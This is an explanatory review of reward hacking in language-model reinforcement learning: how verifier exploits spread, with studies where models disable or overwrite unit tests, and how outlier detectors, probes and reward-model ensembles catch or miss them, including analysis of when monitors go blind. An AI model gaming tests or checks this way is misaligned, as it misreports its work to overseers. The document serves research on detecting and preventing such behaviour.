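Nothing keeps exploits to a small share of the policy's own outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes when that share grows in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program called a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. A set of unit tests is one example of a verifier. Every response is correct, a hack (wrong but accepted) or rejected. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks.

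The expected reward is p, which does not depend on q. The best policy under a KL penalty would also leave q unchanged, because all accepted responses have the same reward and exponential tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If an SFT model produces 18% correct answers, 2% hacks and 80% rejected answers, hacks are a tenth of the accepted answers, so tilting can never raise them above 10% of all answers.

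But training moves towards that policy in small steps, and the steps can change q. Moya and colleagues follow the logarithm of the odds, log(q/(1 − q)), under idealized training without a KL penalty. It changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

Here s_H is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make hacks more likely, and s_G and s_N are the corresponding directions for correct and rejected responses. The last term, called hack bias, is never negative and increases with q, because training reinforces hacking more when more of the accepted responses are hacks. The other term, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses.

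The simplest policy has one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of response. Its leakage is −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2, so the hacked share grows exactly when 2q > 1. Hacks therefore take over if they start as more than half of the accepted responses, and die out otherwise. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so leakage can be higher or lower. If leakage is zero, any hacked share above zero will grow.

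In simulations of one-step decisions, correctness rose along with reward when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5. The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the others were wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. The supervised examples were 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Tilting the initial mixture toward accepted answers would have left about half of the accepted responses correct.

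If the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, a monitor cannot tell from the training record alone whether the accepted responses include hacks. This holds even for a monitor with access to every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's probabilities and gradients. Training never uses the correct answers, so the record would be the same whether the accepted responses were all correct or partly hacks, and the monitor would raise an alarm equally often in both cases. The argument resembles the mirror-image worlds of Everitt and colleagues, and it applies to any outlier score that a developer calculates from the training record alone. It does not apply if the developer also uses outside knowledge, such as the fact that an honest solution has no reason to edit the tests.

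### When exploits become the majority

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of this growth. In its arithmetic puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that tests it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers calculate separately, is 1 only if the arithmetic is right.

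The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to a peak of 80 to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating stayed near zero throughout.

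The initial share of cheats in the data had some effect on later cheating. Khalifa and colleagues set this share at 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples for three smaller models. All three began cheating later when the share was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% regardless of the initial share, whereas Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% when it started from 5% cheats, and at 45% or more when it started from 10% or 20%. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with work on poisoning by Souly and colleagues, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of the size of the data set. When Khalifa's team removed all the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero.

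These cheats were also nearly identical. In the final evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B, more than 99.9% of them disabled the check in the test file. Contamination that clusters this tightly is the hardest to catch with outlier detection.

Cheating does not always increase steadily during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models overwrite the tests for programming problems. For about ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many attempts, but their own solutions failed the new tests. Cheating then declined, and until about step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems, so a developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away. After that, the models began to cheat successfully by replacing the tests with print statements. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%.

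Wu and Tang trace the return to a shortage of honest reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, cheating returned sooner. (*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast such growth before training, partly by estimating which prompts would spread hacking to others.)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Lv reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Random errors mostly just weaken the training signal. If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, the signal is multiplied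 by 1 − a − b, which reaches zero when half of all rewards are reversed. Lv's model learned nothing at 50%. Tolerance varies by model, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy fell from 85.6% with a clean verifier to 0.6% with one that wrongly rewarded a "python" trigger. Zhao trained a policy against an AI judge that scored the start of an argument too highly, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In Li's experiment with another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

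Not every error spreads like this. Zhang found that wrong programs that passed weak tests did not become more common over 800 training steps, and in Egashira's experiments a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The cases show how far exploits can spread, but they don't establish how often this happens in commercial training.

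### Fixed, rolling and batch baselines

How vulnerable a detector is to this growth depends on where its baseline comes from. A fixed baseline is a set of responses that developers collected before reinforcement learning. A rolling baseline uses the policy's outputs from a set number of recent steps, and a batch baseline uses only the outputs in the current batch.

Suppose exploits form a tight cluster 6 standard deviations from the average good response, they make up 1% of outputs at step 0, and their odds double every ten steps. The fixed baseline contains only good responses, and the rolling baseline covers the last 50 steps. The table gives an exploit's z-score against each baseline.

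| Step | Exploits among current outputs | Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Batch baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 14% | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 39% | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 72% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 91% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the batch detector stops flagging exploits at step 30, when they make up 7.5% of outputs. The rolling detector keeps flagging them until about step 49, when they make up nearly a quarter. It lasts longer only if exploits spread quickly relative to its 50-step window. If they spread slowly, the window contains almost the same share of exploits as the current batch, and the two detectors fail at about the same time. Using the median and MAD would delay the failure, but would cause swamping once exploits make up well over half of the baseline.

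Wu and Tang used a batch baseline in one of their remedies. They trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt (here, 16) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each response, they measured the model's internal activity along a "shortcut" direction derived from pairs of sentences about taking or refusing shortcuts. They converted this measurement to a z-score within the group and reduced the reward of any response with a positive z-score.

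One version subtracts twice the z-score from the reward. A successful cheat's reward is 3.5. If all the cheats in a group have the same shortcut score, the penalty shrinks as cheating becomes more common. A single cheat has a z-score of at most 3.9 and loses up to 7.7 points. When eight of the 16 are cheats, each loses at most 2 points, and when 15 are cheats, each loses at most about half a point. The other version multiplies the reward by 1 − 2σ(z), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Since σ(z) is greater than one half for any positive z, every cheat with a shortcut score above the group average loses its whole reward, however common cheating is.

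The results fit this difference. Phi-4-mini ended with a cheating rate of 64.8% under the subtracted penalty and 24.9% under the multiplied one, and Llama-3.2-3B ended with 47.8% and 15.1%. Wu and Tang offer a different explanation, that the multiplied penalty falls mainly on high-reward cheats and spares other responses, but the two explanations could both be true. Neither penalty can help much if all 16 responses cheat, because it then falls on whichever cheats happen to score slightly above the rest.

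A fixed baseline, which the policy cannot affect, might have worked well in this experiment. The shortcut direction was almost the same before and after training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Average shortcut scores stayed level when the models could not access the tests, and rose with cheating when they could. The scores separated cheating responses from others with an AUROC of 97.0%, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style gave only 51 to 57%.

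Exploits can still be in a fixed baseline from the start, as they were in the o4-mini solutions. At 1.2% contamination, a cluster's z-score can reach about 9, so a detector could have flagged those cheats if it had measured the right feature. At 85%, the maximum is 0.42. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) offers some evidence that a reference set can still work with more than 1.2% contamination. Its experiment used the same puzzle, and 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. A model trained only on the proxy reward quickly learned to cheat, but adding a reward learned from the demonstrations kept cheating to a minimum.

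The main weakness of a fixed baseline is false alarms, since good responses also move away from it during training. Updating the baseline would reduce these alarms, but updating it with the policy's own outputs would bring back masking.

### Comparing coding sessions

Language models can also act as detectors by reading a response and judging whether it cheats. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models do this better when they can compare several responses. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, each a record of a coding agent's session with a user. Of these, 249 are benign and the rest contain one or more of 54 types of reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

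The detector received one, five or ten trajectories at a time. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single trajectories and 63% when it could compare them. These are macro F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses, averaged across hacked and benign trajectories, so 63% is not the share of hacks it caught. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points with groups of ten. On single trajectories, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

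Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of benign trajectories in each group. As it fell from 90% to 25%, every model got worse at naming the type of hack it had already detected, which does not show that more hacks went unnoticed. The decline resembles masking, in that the detectors did worse when most of the trajectories they had for comparison were hacks, but the formulas for masking do not predict how a language model will behave, because it does not calculate a mean and a standard deviation. A language model also has some idea of what cheating looks like from its training, which works somewhat like a fixed baseline and lets it catch some hacks with nothing to compare them to.

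The models were much better at identifying mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as leaked information or misused tools. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the session had accepted the work. All the models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

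## Distance from normal inside a reward model

Some of the best evidence that outlier detection can catch reward hacking comes from tests of the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). Its baseline is a fixed set of SFT responses, so exploits that appear during training cannot cause masking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on four language models and 15 data sets and found that reward-hacked responses consistently lay far from the baseline. But it measured distance inside a special kind of reward model and counted only a few conspicuous kinds of exploit. In other representations, especially those with many dimensions, distance can miss a large change in every response.

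### The information bottleneck

A standard reward model computes its score from thousands of features, many of which may have little to do with what people preferred. Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and computes its score from that list alone. They train it with an information bottleneck, a method that keeps the information that predicts people's choices and drops as much of the rest as possible.

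An encoder, which is a language model with an extra output layer, gives each number in the list a mean m and a standard deviation s. During training, the actual value is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a small neural network turns the list of draws into a reward. Training maximizes the average, over all pairs of responses, of

log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − c × (information cost of both responses)

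The first term is the same as for any Bradley-Terry reward model. The information cost is the KL divergence between the list's distribution and pure noise, meaning a standard normal distribution for every number. Each number contributes

½ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response has no penalty, but it carries no information. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of about 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by c = 0.1, the value that worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests. This penalty is worthwhile only if the number improves predictions enough to outweigh it.

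The bottleneck removes information that does not help predict raters' choices, but it may keep features unrelated to quality. If raters favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. Miao and colleagues nevertheless found that policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. InfoRM also did better on unfamiliar comparisons. With Llama2-7B as the underlying model, it scored 68.7% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 64.9% for the standard reward model. On helpfulness comparisons like those in its training data, the two were almost equal, at 73.7% and 73.6%.

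### Counting outliers

To calculate MOP, Miao and colleagues pass a sample of SFT responses through InfoRM's encoder and compute the mean and covariance matrix of the resulting vectors. They then encode the policy's responses and measure each one's squared Mahalanobis distance from the SFT mean.

If the SFT lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distances of ordinary responses follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the list. This gives every response a p-value, the probability that an ordinary response would be at least as far away. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below 0.01. With 128 numbers in the list, ordinary responses have an average squared distance of 128, and the cutoff is about 168. MOP is the share of the policy's responses that are flagged, so a policy that still behaves like the SFT model should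 have a MOP of about 1%.

That 1% is accurate only for a very large baseline, because the chi-squared distribution does not account for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. With 128 dimensions and a baseline of 1,000 responses, about 14% of new responses from the same SFT model would exceed the cutoff. With a baseline of 10,000, about 1.4% would. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the share flagged in a fresh sample of SFT responses instead of assuming 1%.

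Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used an earlier form of this method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applying Mahalanobis distance and a chi-squared test to find abnormal inputs to agents playing Atari games. When the baseline contained abnormal inputs, replacing the ordinary mean and covariance with the robust MCD estimates worked at least as well, and often much better. But those anomalies were noise, deliberate distortions and images from other games. The agent neither produced them nor gained from them, whereas a policy gains reward from its exploits.

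### Results on four models

Miao and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on two human preference datasets published by Anthropic, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and used equal numbers of prompts from each for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then labelled the policies' responses as reward-hacked or normal.

In all four models and on all 15 data sets, the reward-hacked responses were outliers in InfoRM's representation, while the normal responses stayed close to the SFT model's. The evidence is mostly plots, which show a clear separation but not the rates of missed hacks and false alarms. Miao and colleagues tracked MOP during training on all 15 data sets for Llama2-7B and on three for the other models.

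As policies were trained against a standard reward model, their MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 compared these policies' answers with the SFT model's, and the policies' win rates fell late in training. This is better evidence than a rise in MOP alone because it links the outliers to a decline in quality. Stopping training when MOP rose gave a much better Llama2-7B policy than training to the end, and a better one than using a KL penalty.

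Policies trained with InfoRM as the reward model kept a low MOP. They avoided the late decline on helpfulness prompts, but their win rates still slipped on harmlessness prompts. There, a standard reward model with a KL penalty was sometimes better. With Qwen2.5-7B, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons against it and lost 37.8%. (Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting the distance from the reward during training, which turns the detector into part of what the policy optimizes.)

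On one data set with Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while the Euclidean distances of the two groups overlapped heavily. If SFT responses have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in some direction, a move of 1 counts as ten standard deviations in Mahalanobis distance but adds little to Euclidean distance. The hacked responses therefore seem to have differed mainly in directions where SFT responses hardly vary.

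### What the results depend on

Miao and colleagues repeated the analysis inside a standard reward model, where outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. They therefore restrict MOP to InfoRM's representation. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar comparisons, so a developer could not have used accuracy to predict which one was suitable for detecting outliers. The image classifier that Li and colleagues tested on pictures of dogs had a similar problem.

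A developer could still train InfoRM as a separate monitor while using another reward model for training. The runs with the sharpest rise in MOP used this setup, which makes detection easier because the policy isn't rewarded for looking normal to InfoRM. When InfoRM also supplies the reward, a low MOP could mean either that there are few exploits or that InfoRM represents the exploits as good answers. The win rates mostly support the first explanation, though less so on harmlessness prompts. Even when responses are close to familiar data, this doesn't guarantee that they are free of reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found the most reward-hacking damage in the policy whose responses were closest to the reward model's training data, although it compared only three policies.

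The labels are a further limitation. GPT-4 assigned them based on a prompt and a response, with instructions that listed three signs of reward hacking: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. In one example, the policy answered a question about weird Christmas traditions by listing three, then added a long string of good wishes. In another, an answer about soil for cacti drifted into instructions for moving succulents outdoors. A person reading these answers would notice the problem without any statistics.

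Flattery and persuasive wrong answers are not on the list. GPT-4 would probably have labelled the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment as normal, since it was fluent, relevant and not repetitive. The responses labelled normal, which stayed near the baseline, could therefore include subtle exploits. Miao and colleagues showed that three known kinds of bad response are outliers in InfoRM's representation, but their data cannot show whether other kinds are. Wang and colleagues go further in their survey, calling classical anomaly detection "inherently insufficient" because reward hacking has moved from surface features to strategies that models have internalized.

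Two steps before the test also affect how to interpret MOP. Miao and colleagues map the encoded responses in a way that preserves local differences and makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, though this may help less with new exploits than with known ones. They also keep only samples within a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the SFT baseline comes closer to a normal distribution.

If the baseline is already normal, this filter does little harm. With 128 dimensions, discarding the furthest 5% of responses would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 1.4%. But if 5% of the SFT model's responses are legitimate but unusual, such as poems, the filter could remove them all from the baseline. The detector would then flag the policy's poems even if training had not changed them.

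### Why distance weakens in many dimensions

InfoRM's short list also makes outliers easier to detect. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations in every dimension, so ordinary variation in irrelevant dimensions can hide a large change in a relevant one. With d independent dimensions, an ordinary response's squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d).

With 1,000 dimensions, the average squared distance is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 45, and the cutoff for a p-value of 0.01 is about 1,107. Suppose training moves every response by five standard deviations along one dimension. This is a very large change, since fewer than one in a million ordinary responses would be that far out in a given direction. But it adds only 25 to the average squared distance, so the share of flagged responses rises from 1% to about 4%.

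The table shows the effect of the same shift with different numbers of dimensions.

| Number of dimensions | Responses flagged before the shift | Responses flagged after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 21% |
| 256 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 1% | 2% |

The test would flag half of the responses only if the shift were about 6.4 standard deviations with 128 dimensions, or 10.4 with 1,000. The required shift grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. The last row uses as many dimensions as a reward model based on LLaMA 7B has features, so a developer who applied the test to those features could miss nearly all the responses.

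Having many dimensions can also help detection if an exploit changes many features at once. If every response moves by half a standard deviation in each of 1,000 dimensions, the average squared distance rises by 250, and the detector flags more than 99% of responses. So a smooth exploit can be easy to detect from individual responses, even though no single feature looks unusual. Detection depends on the size of the total squared shift relative to the ordinary variation across all dimensions.

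Reducing the number of dimensions removes some irrelevant variation, but the choice of what to remove matters. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the data vary most. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the hacked responses seemed to stand out in directions where SFT responses varied least, which principal component analysis might have discarded.

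### Testing a whole batch

As with a single feature, a test on the average of many responses is much more sensitive to a shared shift. For n responses with average x̄, the test statistic is

n × D(x̄)²

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the baseline mean. If nothing has changed, this statistic follows the same chi-squared distribution as the squared distance of a single response. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 responses, the five-standard-deviation shift adds 100 × 25 = 2,500, which raises the expected value from 1,000 to 3,500. The cutoff is still about 1,107, so the test is practically certain to detect the shift. Even a shift of one standard deviation would trigger it about half the time.

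MOP falls between these two approaches, since it tests each response separately and then combines the results. Among 1,000 responses, a rise from 1% to 4% means about 39 flagged responses instead of 10, too many to be chance. But MOP discards the direction of each deviation, so it cannot use the fact that all the responses moved the same way. In a batch of 100, it would flag about four responses instead of one, and almost 2% of unchanged batches would have four or more by chance.

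Like other tests for a shift, this test cannot distinguish improvement from exploitation, because squared distance has no sign. If one dimension measured helpfulness, a rise of five standard deviations would produce the same statistic as an equal fall.

Inside a reward model, the average can even repeat what the reward already shows. Suppose that the reward is a linear function of the features, r = θᵀx, and that the SFT features follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. Exponential tilting with t = 1/β then moves the average features by tΣθ and leaves Σ unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance of this move is

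√( (tΣθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (tΣθ) ) = t√(θᵀΣθ) = tσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the SFT model. The average reward rises by tσ², so the distance equals the gain in reward divided by σ. If training raises the average reward by two standard deviations, the average features move by exactly two standard deviations, whether the reward model is right or wrong about quality.

When the reward is linear, this is the smallest move that can produce a given gain. A larger move means the policy also changed features in ways that did not contribute to the reward, which might be worth investigating. InfoRM's reward is not linear, and its clearest results came from policies that had optimized a different reward model, so those policies may well have made such extra moves. But an extra move could also be a harmless change in style.

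### Bad points that look typical one at a time

When only some responses are corrupted, a batch contains more information than its average. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* how bad points can each look ordinary but together move the mean a long way. Their example uses normal data with d independent dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical point lies about √d from the true mean, so an adversary can place a fraction ε of the points at that distance, all in the same direction, and move the mean by ε√d.

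With 1,000 dimensions, √d is about 31.6. If 5% of the points lie at that distance in one direction, the mean moves by about 1.6 standard deviations. Each bad point has a squared distance of 1,000, below the cutoff of 1,107, so the chi-squared test flags none of them. A stricter cutoff would remove many good points too.

Taking the median of each dimension separately does not solve this. If the adversary puts 5% of the points at high values in every dimension, each median moves by only about 0.07. Across 1,000 dimensions, these errors combine to a distance of 2.1. The Tukey median, a better generalization of the ordinary median, avoids this growth but is too slow to compute in many dimensions.

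A spectral filter finds the bad points by looking at variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie an average of at least δ/ε away in that direction. They therefore add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. If 5% of points move the mean by 0.5, they must be about 10 standard deviations out on average, and they add at least 5 to a variance that should be 1. The filter computes the covariance matrix and finds the direction with the largest variance, called its top eigenvector. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, the sample mean is provably close to the true one, and the filter stops. Otherwise it measures how far each point lies along the direction, removes some of the most extreme points, and starts again.

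In the example with bad points at 31.6, the variance in their direction is about 48, so the filter finds them immediately. It usually has to remove some good points too, but in Diakonikolas and Kane's basic version, more than two thirds of the points it removes are bad, so every round leaves the data cleaner. The remaining error in the mean depends on ε but does not grow with the number of dimensions.

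These guarantees hold only if the contamination share is small, the developer knows the covariance of the good data or at least a limit on it, and there is enough data. Without knowledge of the covariance, a large variance might only reflect the variety of topics. For normally distributed data, the required sample is of the order of d/ε², or 400,000 points with 1,000 dimensions and 5% contamination. If the developer knows only a limit on the covariance, a sample of the order of d/ε, or about 20,000 points, is nearly enough, but the guaranteed accuracy is worse.

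The earlier example shows the need for data. If 5% of responses shift by five standard deviations along one of 1,000 dimensions, the variance along that dimension rises to 2.2. In 10,000 clean responses, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 1.7, so the shift should stand out. With only 1,000 clean responses, that variance is about 4, which would hide the shift.

The filter is also designed only to protect the mean, so it doesn't need to remove bad points that lie in random directions and cancel one another out. A developer looking for exploits would still want to find those points, because each one is a bad response even if a hundred unrelated exploits together leave the mean unchanged.

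A spectral filter that uses only the current batch also fails as exploits become common. The next table continues the example with 1,000 dimensions, where each exploit differs from a good response by five standard deviations along one dimension. The chi-squared test uses a fixed, clean baseline.

| Share of exploits | All responses flagged by the chi-squared test | Shift in the mean | Variance along the dimension |
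|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 3.4% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 3.9% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The variance is the same when 80% of responses contain the exploit as when 20% do, but at 80% the good responses are the minority, so a filter that removed the smaller group would remove them. Once every response contains the exploit, the variance is back to normal, and only the comparison with the fixed baseline still shows a change, which is entirely in the mean.

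### Mixed results on language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested both kinds of score on the internal activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors' trusted baseline contained only easy questions with names from the first group. The test used harder questions and new names from both groups.

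The best method was a spectral score. It rescales the test data by the baseline's covariance, finds the directions in which variance has grown most, and combines distance along them with ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC averaged 93.6% on Mistral but 79.1% on Llama. No detector worked on every model and task. On Llama, average scores were below 80% for every task except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. Switching detectors seldom helped much, because tasks that were hard for one tended to be hard for the others.

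The spectral score comes from work on poisoned data by Hayase and colleagues, who assumed that bad examples are rare and that no trusted data exist. Johnston and colleagues reversed both assumptions, so their good result on Mistral suggests that a trusted baseline can make a spectral score useful even when anomalies are common. But the score needed a set of test examples to find its direction, so it could not detect the first anomaly to appear.

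In an earlier version of the experiment, all the normal prompts contained the name Alice and all the abnormal ones contained Bob. When each group used many names instead, detection with Mahalanobis distance got worse on most tasks, often by a lot. The detector had apparently been responding to the unfamiliar name as well as the faulty reasoning.

### Using a known direction

A developer who already has examples of an exploit can measure distance along a single direction instead of every direction. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activations of normal responses from those of hacked ones and scores new responses along the resulting direction. With the five-standard-deviation shift, a one-sided test along the right direction would flag 99.6% of hacked responses at a false alarm rate of 1%, however many other dimensions there are.

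*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that such probes can easily monitor reward hacking. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction worked similarly. These methods are closer to classifiers than to outlier detectors, because they require someone to know roughly what the exploit looks like beforehand. They could miss an exploit that moves the activations in a different direction.

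*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tries to derive the direction from preference data instead of a list of known exploits. Good and exploitative responses can both receive high rewards, so one model searches for high-scoring responses while another, the auditor, learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal features. To find training examples for the auditor, the method compares each new response with one that people preferred. It looks for a new response that earns a higher reward but differs from the preferred one in a direction that fits poorly with the usual difference between rejected and preferred answers.

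This avoids treating every large move as suspicious, since a response can move a long way in a direction that people have preferred before. But if raters favoured long answers, length is one of those directions, so the method could still miss padding. It could also mistake a real improvement for an exploit if the preference data contained nothing like it.

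## Disagreement between reward models as a warning sign

A developer can also look for exploits without measuring distance from normal responses, usually by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and treating a response as suspect when their scores diverge. This can catch errors that only some of the models make, but not errors they all share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same raters. Adding more models of the same kind does not help with shared errors.

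### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores r₁, …, r_k from k reward models into a single reward:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, r_k

The mean ignores disagreement, so one model with a large enough error can still raise the average score. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, scaled by λ.

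The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules also require the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not set.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, labelled by a larger gold model. The models differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some runs, 25% of the labels were reversed to imitate disagreement among raters. Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold score never declined with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it did decline with the mean when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules also needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

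Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

−β log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) )

This is the average reward after an adversary has tilted the distribution of scores towards low values, plus β times the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original. If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the worst case. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). However, the variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, its typical relative error is about 71%.

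### Shared bias and independent noise

To see what disagreement measures, write model j's score for a response as

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the response's true value, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is model j's own error. Subtracting the ensemble's mean score from r_j removes both q and c and leaves only u_j minus the average of the individual errors. The variance of the scores therefore contains no information about c.

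The table gives an example with five models and λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling.

| Response | True value | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.4, 0.7, 1.1, 0.5, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0.2 | 6.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −1.49 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 0.2 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.9, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.69 |

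The mean ranks the exploit that fools one model above the good answer, while the other two rules correctly rank that exploit last. But all three rules rank the exploit that fools all five models first. Its scores have a variance of only 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the good answer, so a detector based on disagreement would rate it the safest of the three. Even a thousand models would still give it a mean score of about 1.7 if the added models also overrated it by 1.5 points.

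Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formulas. If the errors are independent of one another, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = (k − 1)/k × Var(u)

Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.21 and each individual error a variance of 0.79, so that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.21. One model's error then has a variance of 1. Averaging ten models reduces this to 0.289, about the same as averaging 3.5 independent models, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.21. This correlation is realistic, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, and also finds the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

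No calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. Suppose every model scores an answer one point higher if it has bullet points. The scores would be the same whether bullet points really make answers one point better or every model overrates such answers by one point. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity always exists unless the developer has some outside measure of quality or makes further assumptions. Checking models for contradictory answers has a similar limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find.

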